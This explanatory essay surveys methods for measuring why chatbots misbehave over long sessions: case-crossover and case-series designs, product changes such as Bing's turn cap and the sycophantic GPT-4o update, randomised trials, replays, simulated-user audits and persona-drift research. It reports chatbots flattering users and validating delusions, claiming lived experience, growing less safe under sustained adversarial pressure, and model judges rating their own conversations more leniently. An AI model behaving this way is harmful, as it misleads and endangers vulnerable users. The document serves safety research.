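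For chatbots, the event could be the first bad reply a user receives. The analyst records whether the session had already passed 50 replies at that point, then does the same for a reply chosen at random from those the user received in the month before. Suppose 100 users have had a bad reply. For 60 of them, the answer is the same at both points, so their data can't show whether length matters. Another 28 were past reply 50 only at the bad reply, and 12 only at the comparison reply. The estimated odds ratio is 28/12, or about 2.3.

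The analyst should choose the comparison moments from the user's replies rather than from all the minutes in the month. Most people aren't talking to a chatbot at a random minute, so a comparison with random minutes would mainly show that failures happen during use.

An advantage of this design is that nothing after the failure affects the result. If a bad reply keeps Ben up until dawn or makes him delete the app, the comparison stays the same, because the session's length at the moment of failure was already fixed. Bots et al. recommend designs like this for events that often end the observation, such as fatal ones.

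The main weakness is the assumption that exposure does not become more or less common over time for other reasons. Suppose session length has no effect, but users start having longer sessions, so that 20% of replies come after the fiftieth in the comparison month and 50% do by the time of the failure. Of 100 users, about 40 would be past reply 50 only at the failure (0.5 × 0.8) and 10 only at the comparison reply (0.2 × 0.5), so the odds ratio would be 4 rather than 1.

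The case-time-control design corrects for this by making the same comparison, at matching dates, in users who had no failure. If their odds ratio is also 4, dividing one ratio by the other gives 1. The correction works only if both groups' habits changed at the same pace, which is doubtful if people developing a delusion lengthen their sessions faster than other users.

Case-crossover studies are particularly poorly suited to testing the effect of memory. If everyone who turns memory on leaves it on, any user whose setting differs between the two moments had it off at the earlier comparison reply and on at the failure. The odds ratio will then be infinite even if memory has no effect on failures. Bots and colleagues call this persistent-user bias and describe it for drugs that people take for years.

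### The self-controlled case series

The self-controlled case series also uses only people who had an event, but it counts events over a whole observation period, before and after the exposure. Farrington (1995) derived it in *Relative incidence estimation from case series for vaccine safety evaluation* to study events in the weeks after a vaccination.

Whitaker, Farrington and colleagues (2005), in *The self-controlled case series method*, use the example of ten children in Oxford who had viral meningitis in their second year of life. The researchers wanted to know whether one type of mumps vaccine had caused it. They took days 15 to 35 after vaccination as the risk period, based on how long the virus takes to multiply. Nine of the children had such a 21-day period during the year, so about half a case would be expected in those periods by chance (9 × 21/365). Five of the ten cases occurred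 in those periods. After adjustment for age, the estimated rate was 12 times as high in the risk period as at other times, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 48.

The calculation rests on a conditional likelihood. It takes as given that a person had a certain number of events and works out how probable it was that they would fall where they did. Suppose a user receives 200 replies in short sessions and 800 in long ones. Let a be the user's own failure rate in short sessions and ρ the factor by which long sessions multiply it. The expected number of failures is 200a in short sessions and 800aρ in long ones, so the probability that a given failure falls in a long session is

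800aρ / (200a + 800aρ) = 4ρ / (1 + 4ρ)

The probability no longer depends on the user's own rate, a, so it would be the same whether that rate was high because of loneliness, paranoia or a tendency to ask dangerous questions.

This user had 10 failures, 9 of them in long sessions. If length had no effect (ρ = 1), each failure would have an 80% chance of falling in a long session, so we would expect 8. The best estimate of ρ is 2.25, the value that makes the expected share of failures in long sessions equal to the observed 90%. Dividing the failure rate in long sessions (9 in 800) by the rate in short sessions (1 in 200) gives the same answer.

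One user's data leave this estimate very uncertain. Even if session length had no effect, 9 or more of the 10 failures would fall in long sessions 38% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.3 to 99. If 30 users had the same record, the interval would narrow to about 1.5 to 3.3. To combine users, an analyst multiplies the probabilities for all their failures and finds the ρ that makes the product largest.

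Users who have only long or only short sessions contribute nothing to the estimate of ρ, because all their failures must fall in that one kind of session whatever ρ is. Users with no failures contribute nothing either, because there is no timing to explain. The result therefore describes people who had both kinds of session and at least one failure, and it may not hold for someone whose sessions have always been long.

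The method also can't estimate how common misbehaviour is. A ratio of 2.25 could mean 9 failures per 1,000 replies instead of 4, or 9 per million instead of 4. A company deciding whether to cap sessions would need the actual rates as well.

Farrington's method seems well suited to archives of donated chats, where every donor may have reported harm and nobody knows how many users the donors were drawn from. But it needs each person's complete log. Suppose the user with 10 failures had donated all the long sessions but left out 100 of the 200 short-session replies because nothing interesting happened in them. The failure rate in short sessions would double to 1 in 100, and the estimated ratio would fall from 2.25 to about 1.1.

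### Bad nights, repeated failures and lingering memories

A bad night can cause both a long session and a failure. If the matching example described Ben's ordinary and bad nights instead of calm and distressed users, his sessions would give the same misleading ratio of 2.17, even though length has no effect.

Comparing Ben with himself is therefore not necessarily safer than comparing him with someone else. One person's state could vary more from night to night than average distress varies between groups of users. An analyst could adjust for the hour, Ben's sleep or the mood of his opening message, or compare long and short sessions from the same evening. The E-value still applies, but as Bots and colleagues point out, it now describes how strong a confounder that changes within a person would have to be to explain away the association.

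A failure can also lengthen the session it occurs in. In the worked example, suppose one of the nine failures in long sessions happened early and turned a short session into a long one. Moving that failure back to the short sessions leaves 8 failures in about 800 replies in long sessions and 2 in about 200 in short ones, and the apparent effect of length disappears. Grouping replies by how many came before them, instead of by the session's eventual length, avoids this error. But this again compares early replies with late ones, which has the problems described above.

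A bad reply can make a user stop using the chatbot altogether. This violates the method's requirement that events must not affect later exposure, a requirement Whitaker and colleagues regard as the method's most important limitation. Suppose every user has a week of short sessions followed by a week of long ones, with the same number of replies and the same small failure rate in both weeks. Half of those who get a bad reply leave for good at the end of that week. Users who leave after the first week never have a long session, so they drop out of the comparison. Only half of the failures in short sessions still count, so failures appear about twice as common in long sessions even though length has no effect.

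This problem was serious in a French study of strokes after COVID-19 vaccination, which Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie, Jabagi and colleagues (2022) describe in *A modified self-controlled case series method for event-dependent exposures*. People who had just had a stroke postponed their vaccination or never had it. *Delayed Exposures and Pre-Exposure Periods in Self-Controlled Case Series Studies* discusses the common remedy of treating a short period before each exposure separately. In the French data, this period had no obviously right length. The vaccine appeared to raise the risk of stroke when no period was treated separately, and to lower it when all the time before vaccination was.

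Ghebremichael-Weldeselassie and colleagues used a version of the method that ignores any exposure after the event. For people who died, they counted time up to the planned end of the study, because the date of death depended on the date of the stroke. An analyst could do the same for users who quit after a bad reply. But this version works only if the length of each risk period is known when it starts. That might suit a two-week effect of switching memory on, but nobody knows at the first reply how long a session will last.

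The basic method also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which is implausible for a chatbot that has just claimed to be conscious. If the nine failures in long sessions were one claim and eight repetitions of it, the user had one independent episode in the 800 long-session replies and one in the other 200, and the estimated ratio falls from 2.25 to 0.25. Whitaker and colleagues suggest counting only the first event in each episode or, if that isn't enough, only each person's first event. Counting only each person's first event works only when events are rare. Bots and colleagues put the limit at 10% of people having an event over the study period, and many heavy users would have a higher risk than that.

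Memory can carry the effect of one session into the next. Suppose long sessions double the failure rate, and what the chatbot stores from them also doubles the rate in any short session the next day. If half of Ben's short-session replies come on such days, his short-session rate is 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, and the ratio of his long-session rate to his short-session rate is 1.33 instead of 2. Drug researchers exclude data from a wash-out period while the last dose wears off, but a stored memory may not wear off until someone deletes it. The analyst could use only short sessions from before Ben's first long one, but then anything else that changed over time would be confounded with session length.

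One such change is in the model itself. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-5's results on the SpiralBench benchmark from shortly after the model's launch in August 2025 with results from early October. In August, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in testing is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

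If Ben's sessions had grown longer over those two months, comparing him with his earlier self would have made length look protective. The case series can adjust for calendar time, as it did for age in the Oxford example. Users who never have long sessions help with this adjustment, because their failures show how the rate changed over time without a change in session length.

### Product changes as natural experiments

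A change that a company makes for everyone on one date can help, because Ben didn't choose the date and it has nothing to do with his bad nights. Researchers can then compare each user before and after the change, although anything else that changed at the same time may also have contributed to a difference.

The best-known change to session length came in February 2023, when Microsoft announced in *The new Bing & Edge* that it was limiting Bing's chatbot to 5 turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question and one reply. After 5 turns, the conversation was cleared and users had to start a new one. Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

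The cap could have helped distinguish drift from user selection. Suppose people with long sessions had received 2 bad replies per 1,000 in their first five turns and 10 per 1,000 later. After the cap, they could continue only by starting new short sessions. If the long history had caused the higher rate, the rate should have fallen to about 2 per 1,000 in all the short sessions. If the users' state or requests had caused it, the replies that would previously have come late in a long session should still have been bad about 10 times in 1,000. The rate among people who had never gone past five turns would show whether anything else had changed.

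According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the chatbot also began to decline personal questions, including "How are you?". That could have lowered the misbehaviour rate at any session length, especially for people who had come for company. Microsoft's announcement gave no misbehaviour rates, and an outside analysis would have needed the company's logs.

Microsoft soon began raising the cap, first to six turns per session. Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023) reports a rise from 10 to 15 turns on 13 March 2023. On the same day, Microsoft was testing shorter, quicker replies in the chatbot's "Balanced" mode. The "Precise" and "Creative" modes were unchanged, so an analyst with the logs could have looked only at those to keep the new replies from confusing the comparison. Again, no before-and-after analysis of users is widely known.

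The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model, while users still chose how long their sessions lasted. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

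The same people therefore used the old model, the new one and the old one again within a week. If their rate of bad replies rose with the update and fell with the rollback, a slow change in their lives is unlikely to explain it. Researchers could also use the episode to test for feedback. If people's sessions grew longer under the more flattering model and shorter after it, the chatbot's behaviour was probably part of the reason.

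Everyone had the update with its original instructions for only about two days, over a weekend. The weekend before was Easter, so neither it nor the surrounding weekdays would be an ideal comparison. Once complaints had spread, some people probably tested the chatbot's flattery on purpose, which would have changed the requests it received.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, memory and more recent data. OpenAI suspects that together they increased sycophancy. A jump in the failure rate would therefore show the effect of the whole update, but not of any one part. OpenAI's checks before release did not measure sycophancy, so it would have to score stored conversations. Its account includes no rates for those days, and no widely known study compares the same users across them.

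The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the rollback reached free users overnight and paying users later on 29 April. In the few hours between, an analyst could compare the two groups, measuring each against its own earlier rate, but the changed instructions had already removed much of the difference between the versions.

A longer stagger would be much more useful, for instance if a company gave memory to half its users in March and the rest in June. Suppose the first group's rate rises from 2.0 to 3.0 bad replies per 1,000 in the weeks after it gets memory, while the waiting group's rate rises from 2.4 to 2.8. Something other than memory raised the waiting group's rate by 0.4, so the estimated effect of memory is the remaining 0.6 of the first group's rise. This difference-in-differences calculation assumes that without memory,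 both groups' rates would have risen by the same amount, which is less convincing if paying customers go first.

The analyst should count everyone who was offered memory, including those who turned it off, because leaving them out would let user selection bias the comparison again. The analyst also shouldn't expect a sudden jump, because memory is nearly empty on the first day. A new model released in the same weeks wouldn't bias the comparison if both groups got it at the same time and it affected them equally. Announcements are harder to deal with, because people who have just heard that the chatbot will remember them may tell it different things. There doesn't seem to be a well-known published analysis that studies a memory release this way.

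Break reminders change session length less forcefully than a cap. If the reminder appears after an hour, for example, an analyst can take sessions that reached the one-hour mark and compare those from before the feature was introduced with those from after. Both groups have the same experience up to that point, and the only difference should be that some users in the later group then stop. Selecting only the users who took the advice would bias the comparison, because they are probably in a better state than those who ignored it.

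OpenAI introduced reminders in ChatGPT in August 2025, the same month it launched GPT-5, so a simple comparison of July with September would mix the effect of the reminder with that of the new model. An analyst could estimate the new model's effect from sessions that ended before the reminder was due, provided that the model changed short and long sessions alike. Here too, there is no well-known published analysis of misbehaviour.

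Counting failures only within the session would also make the reminder look better than it is. If Ben closes the conversation at midnight and opens a new one ten minutes later, the failures he would have seen in the first session may occur in the second. A fairer measure is the number of bad replies each user receives across all sessions over the following week.

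## What do randomised trials and replayed conversations add?

When a company changes its chatbot for everyone on one date, anything else that happened that week can distort a before-and-after comparison. If the company instead assigns the change to users at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance, in both measured and unmeasured traits. The effect that a randomised comparison estimates depends on what researchers assign.

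| Assigned at random | What the comparison estimates | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The effect of using one model instead of another | Better replies to the same messages, and changes in what users write |
| Personality | The effect of, say, a warmer manner in the same model | The parts of that manner, such as flattery and claims of feeling |
| Memory | The effect of having the feature | Its effect on replies, and its effect on users' habits |
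| Session limit | The effect of ending sessions early | Drift and feedback, because a limit stops both |
| How much history the model can see | Drift and whatever follows from it | The length of the history and its content |

Random assignment makes the whole groups comparable, but not the people still talking at reply 100. Suppose a flattering model and a plain one both misbehave in 1 of every 1,000 replies to calm users and 5 of every 1,000 to distressed ones. The flattering model keeps distressed users talking, so they make up half of those left at reply 100, compared with a fifth for the plain model. At that reply, the flattering model's misbehaviour rate is 3.0 per 1,000 and the plain model's is 1.8, although both treat each kind of user the same. The number of bad replies per person assigned still fairly measures each model's total effect.

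A trial of a session limit should also count everyone, even people who never reach it. Suppose 10,000 users with a limit of 50 replies receive 1,000 bad replies in a week, and 10,000 users without a limit receive 1,200. If 5% of users would normally pass 50 replies, and the limit changes nothing for the rest, those 500 people account for the whole difference of 200. The limit spares each of them 0.4 bad replies on average, although nobody can tell who they are in the limited group. This calculation is wrong if the limit also changes how other people use the chatbot, for instance by making them hurry.

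### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest month-long trial of a chatbot's manner, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. The trial recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed it.

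The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. To change its manner, the researchers used a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it wrote. A multiplier, λ, set the strength and direction of the change. At +1 the chatbot joked, confided, simulated emotion and claimed to have lived experience, while at −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five values of λ. They also randomly assigned the topic (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot could draw on the participant's earlier chats.

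In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session that gap had shrunk to 4 points, but the gap in attachment had grown. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose more steeply over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. These participants also reported about 6 points more interest in future AI companionship.

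This supports one link in the feedback loop, because the chatbot's manner changed how much people wanted to come back. But the trial fixed the schedule of conversations, so it can't show whether people would have talked for longer. It also didn't compare misbehaviour rates. Claims of lived experience, which many standards would count as misbehaviour, were part of the treatment.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, so a trial that compared only the extremes could have missed much of the effect. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 has a λ of about 0.28.

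Memory had surprisingly little effect. Participants noticed it, rating the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI slightly more conscious (5 points), but it had no clear effect on how engaging people found the chatbot or on their mental health. If attachment is much more common in ordinary accounts with memory, much of the difference may come from who chooses to turn memory on. The trial can't settle this, because a month of short chats gives a chatbot far less to remember than a year of heavy use.

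Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long group with 1,506 other people who had a single session. The odds of choosing to say goodbye to the chatbot at the end were twice as high after a month. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to them, so they don't treat the comparison as causal.

### Counting harmful advice that nobody received

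Researchers can also count bad replies in a trial without letting participants see them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, assigned 2,302 people in the UK to one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and a ninth discussed their hobbies. The eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the prompt stressed safety or was minimal, whether the advice was specific or general, and whether the model received the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers.

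A classifier checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any that looked harmful. When the researchers read the flagged replies, they judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have received at least one of these. The true rate may be higher, because nobody reviewed the replies that the classifier passed.

The rate did not differ clearly between groups, so neither the safety prompt nor the personal details appeared to matter. However, 22 people are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Even if all 22 had been in the advice groups, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 between those with and without personal details would occur by chance 13% of the time.

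Personal details did affect whether people followed the advice. Two to three weeks later, 77.7% of those whose chatbot had the details said they had followed it, compared with 73.6% of the others. Memory could therefore make bad replies more harmful without making them more common, though the study covered only a single session and used details collected in advance.

The filter also removed one kind of feedback, because participants couldn't become more distressed by harmful replies they never saw. The trial therefore measured how often GPT-4o produced such replies in conversations that no earlier harmful reply had affected.

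### How a replay works

Trials with people are slow, and they rarely produce many serious failures. In a replay, researchers run a model again from a stored conversation with one element changed. They can do this thousands of times, and only the people or programs that score the replies read them.

1. Choose a stored user message, along with everything the model received with it, including hidden instructions and memories.
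2. Make a second version that differs in one respect, such as a shorter history, no memories or a different model.
3. Generate many replies to each version, because a model can answer the same input differently each time.
4. Score the replies without knowing which version produced them.
5. Subtract one failure rate from the other, then average the differences over many conversations.

Suppose Ben's message comes after 150 earlier ones. When the model generates 200 replies with the full history, 30 are bad (15%). When it generates 200 with only the last ten messages, 12 are bad (6%). The same person wrote the same message in both versions, so user selection can't explain the difference of 9 percentage points. Unless the difference is due to chance, the earlier 140 messages must have caused it.

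Removing the earlier messages from a conversation changes both its length and its content. To separate the two effects, researchers can add a third version in which the earlier messages are about something harmless.

| History before the same user message | Bad replies |
|---|---|
| 10 messages | 4% |
| 200 messages, mostly about cookery | 5% |
| 200 messages, mostly about the neighbours' plot | 12% |

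In this invented example, length alone adds 1 point and the content of the history adds another 7. Shortening the history would prevent both increases, but a company that wanted to keep long conversations could concentrate on the content.

Generating more replies makes the estimate for each conversation more precise, but it doesn't add people. If the true effect varies between conversations with a standard deviation σ, the variance of the average effect is roughly

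σ²/n + 2p(1 − p)/(nm)

for n conversations, m replies per version and a failure rate near p. With 20 conversations, σ = 10 points and p = 0.1, one reply per version gives a standard error of 9.7 points and 100 replies give 2.4. A million replies would still leave it at 2.2. The only way below that is to replay more conversations, preferably from more people.

A replay also can't show how Ben would have responded if the shorter history had produced a calmer reply. Changing the model creates a related problem, because the old model's replies remain in the history. A new model that would have calmed Ben at reply 20 still has to answer what he wrote after 130 more encouraging replies, so the replay may understate how much it would have helped him.

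### SIM-VAIL

A simulated user can write the missing next message. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, which pairs each of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with each of six intents, such as seeking validation for a belief or permission for a risky action, to make 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, giving 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another Claude model rated each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

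Because the researchers assigned the vulnerabilities, no real user's choices could confound the comparison. Among these vulnerabilities, concern was highest for psychosis and mania and lowest for obsessive–compulsive disorder. Chatbots behaved less worryingly with simulated healthy adults who had the same six intents. Concern also depended on how vulnerability and intent combined. Simulated users with obsessive–compulsive disorder generally drew little concerning behaviour, except when they sought emotional dependence or help with a risky action.

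Concern also rose from turn to turn, faster for mania and psychosis than for the other vulnerabilities. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure and could press harder as they went on, which weakens this rise as evidence of drift.

The length of a conversation also depended on its outcome, because the simulated user could stop once the chatbot had failed or the conversation seemed complete. Most conversations ended before turn 10. When Weilnhammer and colleagues extended 766 of them to ten turns, the average concern score for the whole conversation rose by 5.4%, or 0.23 points. This suggests that early stopping didn't distort the scores much, but it doesn't show what long sessions do. The extension added only about 2.3 turns per conversation, and those turns could reveal little more where the chatbot had already failed.

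Two further experiments started from the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7. In one, the researchers replaced the user's preceding message with a calmer version and regenerated the chatbot's reply. They also generated a new reply to the original message, because a reply chosen for its high score tends to score lower when regenerated, even if nothing else has changed.

In the other experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the simulated user and the chatbot continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unaltered conversation, and the difference averaged about 0.4 points over five turns, with no clear sign of fading. This tests feedback directly, at least in a simulation, because the user could now respond to the change.

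Changing the user's message had a much larger immediate effect. Dividing each published test statistic by the square root of the number of conversations gives a standardised difference of about 1.7 for the user's message and 0.4 for the chatbot's. (The paper gives the number of conversations as 518 in one place and 482 in another, which makes no difference to these figures.)

The comparison between chatbots needs some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average concern score, 1.02, compared with 3.02 for GPT-5. Because one Claude model played the users and another did the scoring, the researchers tested Sonnet again with GPT-5 in both roles, and its score rose to 1.9. They say this rules out favouritism, but they compared the new score with the other chatbots' scores from the original test. Sonnet also scored the individual turns, including its own, and a separate check found that models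 rated their own conversations 0.9 points less concerning than other judges did. The gaps between chatbots are large enough that Sonnet may well be the least concerning of those tested, but its turn-by-turn scores are less trustworthy.

### When length means more pressure or more disclosures

Much longer simulated conversations show a steeper decline. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim, and a classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

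| Model and subject of the request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

(The paper counts messages from both sides, so its depths of 11 and 101 correspond to the 6th and 51st replies.)

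These are rates per reply, so more opportunities to fail can't explain the decline. User selection can't explain it either, because the simulated users kept going to the planned end. The first-reply figures are imprecise, since each appears to rest on only 20 replies. A model with a true safe rate of 85% would give 20 safe replies out of 20 about 4% of the time.

The users' pressure accumulated as the conversations got longer. Salmani and Lewis argue that the conversation history matters, because the classifier rated the users' messages as increasingly safe while the chatbots' replies got worse. This is suggestive, but they acknowledge that a harmless-looking request to continue can be dangerous after an unsafe reply. They state that they did not isolate the effect of length, and replaying the late messages after an equally long but innocent conversation would help do so. The study also used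 only two harmful requests, so it can't show how common such a decline is.

Judd, Vaz and colleagues, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, studied how a model responds as signs of suicide risk accumulate. They had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt, one per message. Participants put each prepared statement into their own words and judged each reply from OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Five fictional clients disclosed the risk factors in different random orders, which helps separate the effect of a disclosure's position from the effect of the risk factor itself.

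Only 14% of the 829 replies invited the client to keep talking about the risk. For disclosures of past self-harm without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the first message to 0.8% at the seventh. Judd and colleagues consider this withdrawal a hazard because a person in crisis may feel dismissed.

Over the same seven messages, OLMo became more likely to acknowledge the risk explicitly, and the odds rose by 62% for roughly every two messages. The model therefore improved on acknowledgement but got worse on invitations as the conversation grew, so a researcher who scored only one of them would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

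Length and the number of disclosures increased together in this design, so by the seventh message OLMo had both a longer history and seven reasons for concern. Conversations with six ordinary messages followed by one disclosure would show whether length alone makes the model withdraw. The script also continued regardless of OLMo's replies, so the study excludes feedback, as a replay does.

### Does topic or turn count predict drift?

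Other research looks inside the model. *Persona drift* is a model's gradual departure from the character its company trained it to present. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that earlier work found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation between copies of LLaMA-2-70B.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, measured how far a model departs from its usual helpful character. They recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models while the models were answering questions normally and while playing roles such as a ghost or a bard. For each model, they subtracted the average activity for the roles from the average for normal answers. This gave a direction in the model's activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. A low position on the axis means the model is behaving less like its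 usual self.

They then simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed near their usual position when the simulated user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The maximum length was the same for all four subjects, so turn count alone can't explain why the models drifted on only two of them.

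The text of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position at the next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in the change from one reply to the next. The second figure could be low even if messages move the model a lot, because consecutive messages may be much alike. For example, a user who writes ten despairing messages in a row can keep the model in the same unusual position throughout, which leaves almost no change to predict.

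Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position. But they didn't include turn count in this regression, and each message depends on the conversation so far. If people confide more as they go on, the estimated effect of the latest message will include some of the effect of length. Giving the model the same message at turn 2 and at turn 15 would be a better test.

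A separate experiment shows that harmful replies can become more common with almost no conversation history. The researchers had a model answer one question in an assigned role, then asked an unrelated harmful question. The further the first answer was from the usual position, the more often the second was harmful (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The kind of role also mattered. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual position, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

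In a test of role-playing prompts, keeping the model's internal activity from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on the general ability tests. This makes it more plausible that the activity's position on the axis helps cause such replies. The test did not use long, ordinary sessions, where the reduction could be quite different.

### Crossing vulnerability, length and memory

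None of these experiments varies vulnerability, length and memory independently. A factorial experiment would test every combination of the three, with the same final request in each. Here are invented failure rates per 1,000 replies.

| User and history | No memory | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, short | 2 | 2 |
| Calm, long | 4 | 4 |
| Distressed, short | 10 | 14 |
| Distressed, long | 20 | 40 |

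A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. The four long conditions average 17 per 1,000 and the four short ones average 7, so the main effect of length is 10. By the same method, the main effect of memory is 6 and that of vulnerability is 18.

The effect of length is 2 for calm users and 18 for distressed ones, so no user in the table experiences the average effect. The difference between the two effects, 16, is the interaction between length and vulnerability. Memory adds nothing for calm users, but for distressed ones it adds 4 in short conversations and 20 in long ones, which is an interaction among all three factors. In this example, a company could prevent much of the harm by restricting memory only in long conversations with distressed users.

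Whether session length and user distress interact can depend on whether effects are measured as ratios or differences. Without memory, length doubles the failure rate for both calm and distressed users, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But it adds 2 failures per 1,000 for calm users and 10 for distressed ones, so there is an interaction on the difference scale. Differences are more useful for predicting how many bad replies a change would prevent.

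Main effects also depend on the mix of users. The experiment gives calm and distressed users equal weight, but if only 5% of replies went to distressed users, the average effect of length would be 2.8 per 1,000 (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 18) instead of 10. Readers of a factorial study should therefore look at the individual cells before applying its averages to ordinary traffic.

Detecting interactions also takes much more data than detecting main effects. If the groups are the same size and have similar variation, the estimate of a two-way interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, and the estimate of a three-way interaction has sixteen times the variance. Detecting a three-way interaction as large as a main effect would therefore take about sixteen times as many independent replies.

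In a replay or a simulation, researchers can assign memory, session length and user distress, although "distressed" then means only that the text sounds distressed. With real people, they can measure distress beforehand and randomise memory and a session limit separately among calm and distressed users. This would show whether memory is more harmful for distressed people, but not whether distress itself is the reason, because those users might also be lonelier or discuss different things.

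### How closely do simulated users resemble real ones?

Individual messages from simulated users can be convincing. Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 doctors to rate exchanges from SIM-VAIL, and the doctors judged 80% of the users' messages broadly plausible or genuine and 1% clearly artificial. But the doctors saw one exchange at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a real person would have stayed for ten turns or changed in the same way during the conversation. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

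A simulator can write realistic messages and still respond unrealistically to the chatbot. A real person who reads a frightening reply might close the laptop, call a friend, or lie awake and come back the next evening. The simulated users in these studies were given a role and usually a particular chatbot failure to try to provoke. They don't get tired, and they have nobody except the chatbot to keep them company or disagree with them.

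Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a risk floor, because a limited set of profiles will miss some of the harms real people encounter. That is reasonable for the range of harms but not for their frequency, since users who are trying to cause failures could easily produce them more often than ordinary patients would. The tests also used the models without the memory, hidden instructions and extra safeguards that commercial chatbots may have.

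Researchers could test a user simulator on stored conversations by having it write the next message and comparing its message with what the real user wrote. They should also compare how often the simulator and real users end conversations, since a simulator that never ends them will produce too many long sessions. A simulator could pass both tests on average and still fail for people in psychosis, so it would need separate checks for each group it is supposed to represent.

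### Assigning vulnerable people to risk

The people whose reactions matter most are the hardest to include in a trial. Luettgau and colleagues limited their study to one structured conversation in the general population partly for ethical reasons, and note that varying the severity of participants' problems would be ethically very challenging. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent and monitored participants throughout, but their sample also represented the general population. Neither study's results necessarily apply to someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality.

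A more defensible trial would randomise protection. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot heavily and assign half of them a session limit, a safer model or a period with the chatbot's memory turned off, while the others continue as before. Nobody would receive a riskier chatbot than the one they had chosen. The trial would estimate the effect of removing an exposure, which a company needs to know when considering such a change.

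The comparison group would still need protection. Researchers who saw a chatbot encouraging someone towards suicide would have to intervene, which would make that group's experience safer than ordinary use. The measured benefit of the limit or the safer model would then probably be smaller than the real benefit.

Some participants will also get worse for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. In the advice trial, roughly 6–8% of people in each group, including those who had only discussed their hobbies, moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or worsened reliably, within two to three weeks. A safety committee would therefore have to compare the groups during the trial and decide in advance how large a difference would stop it.
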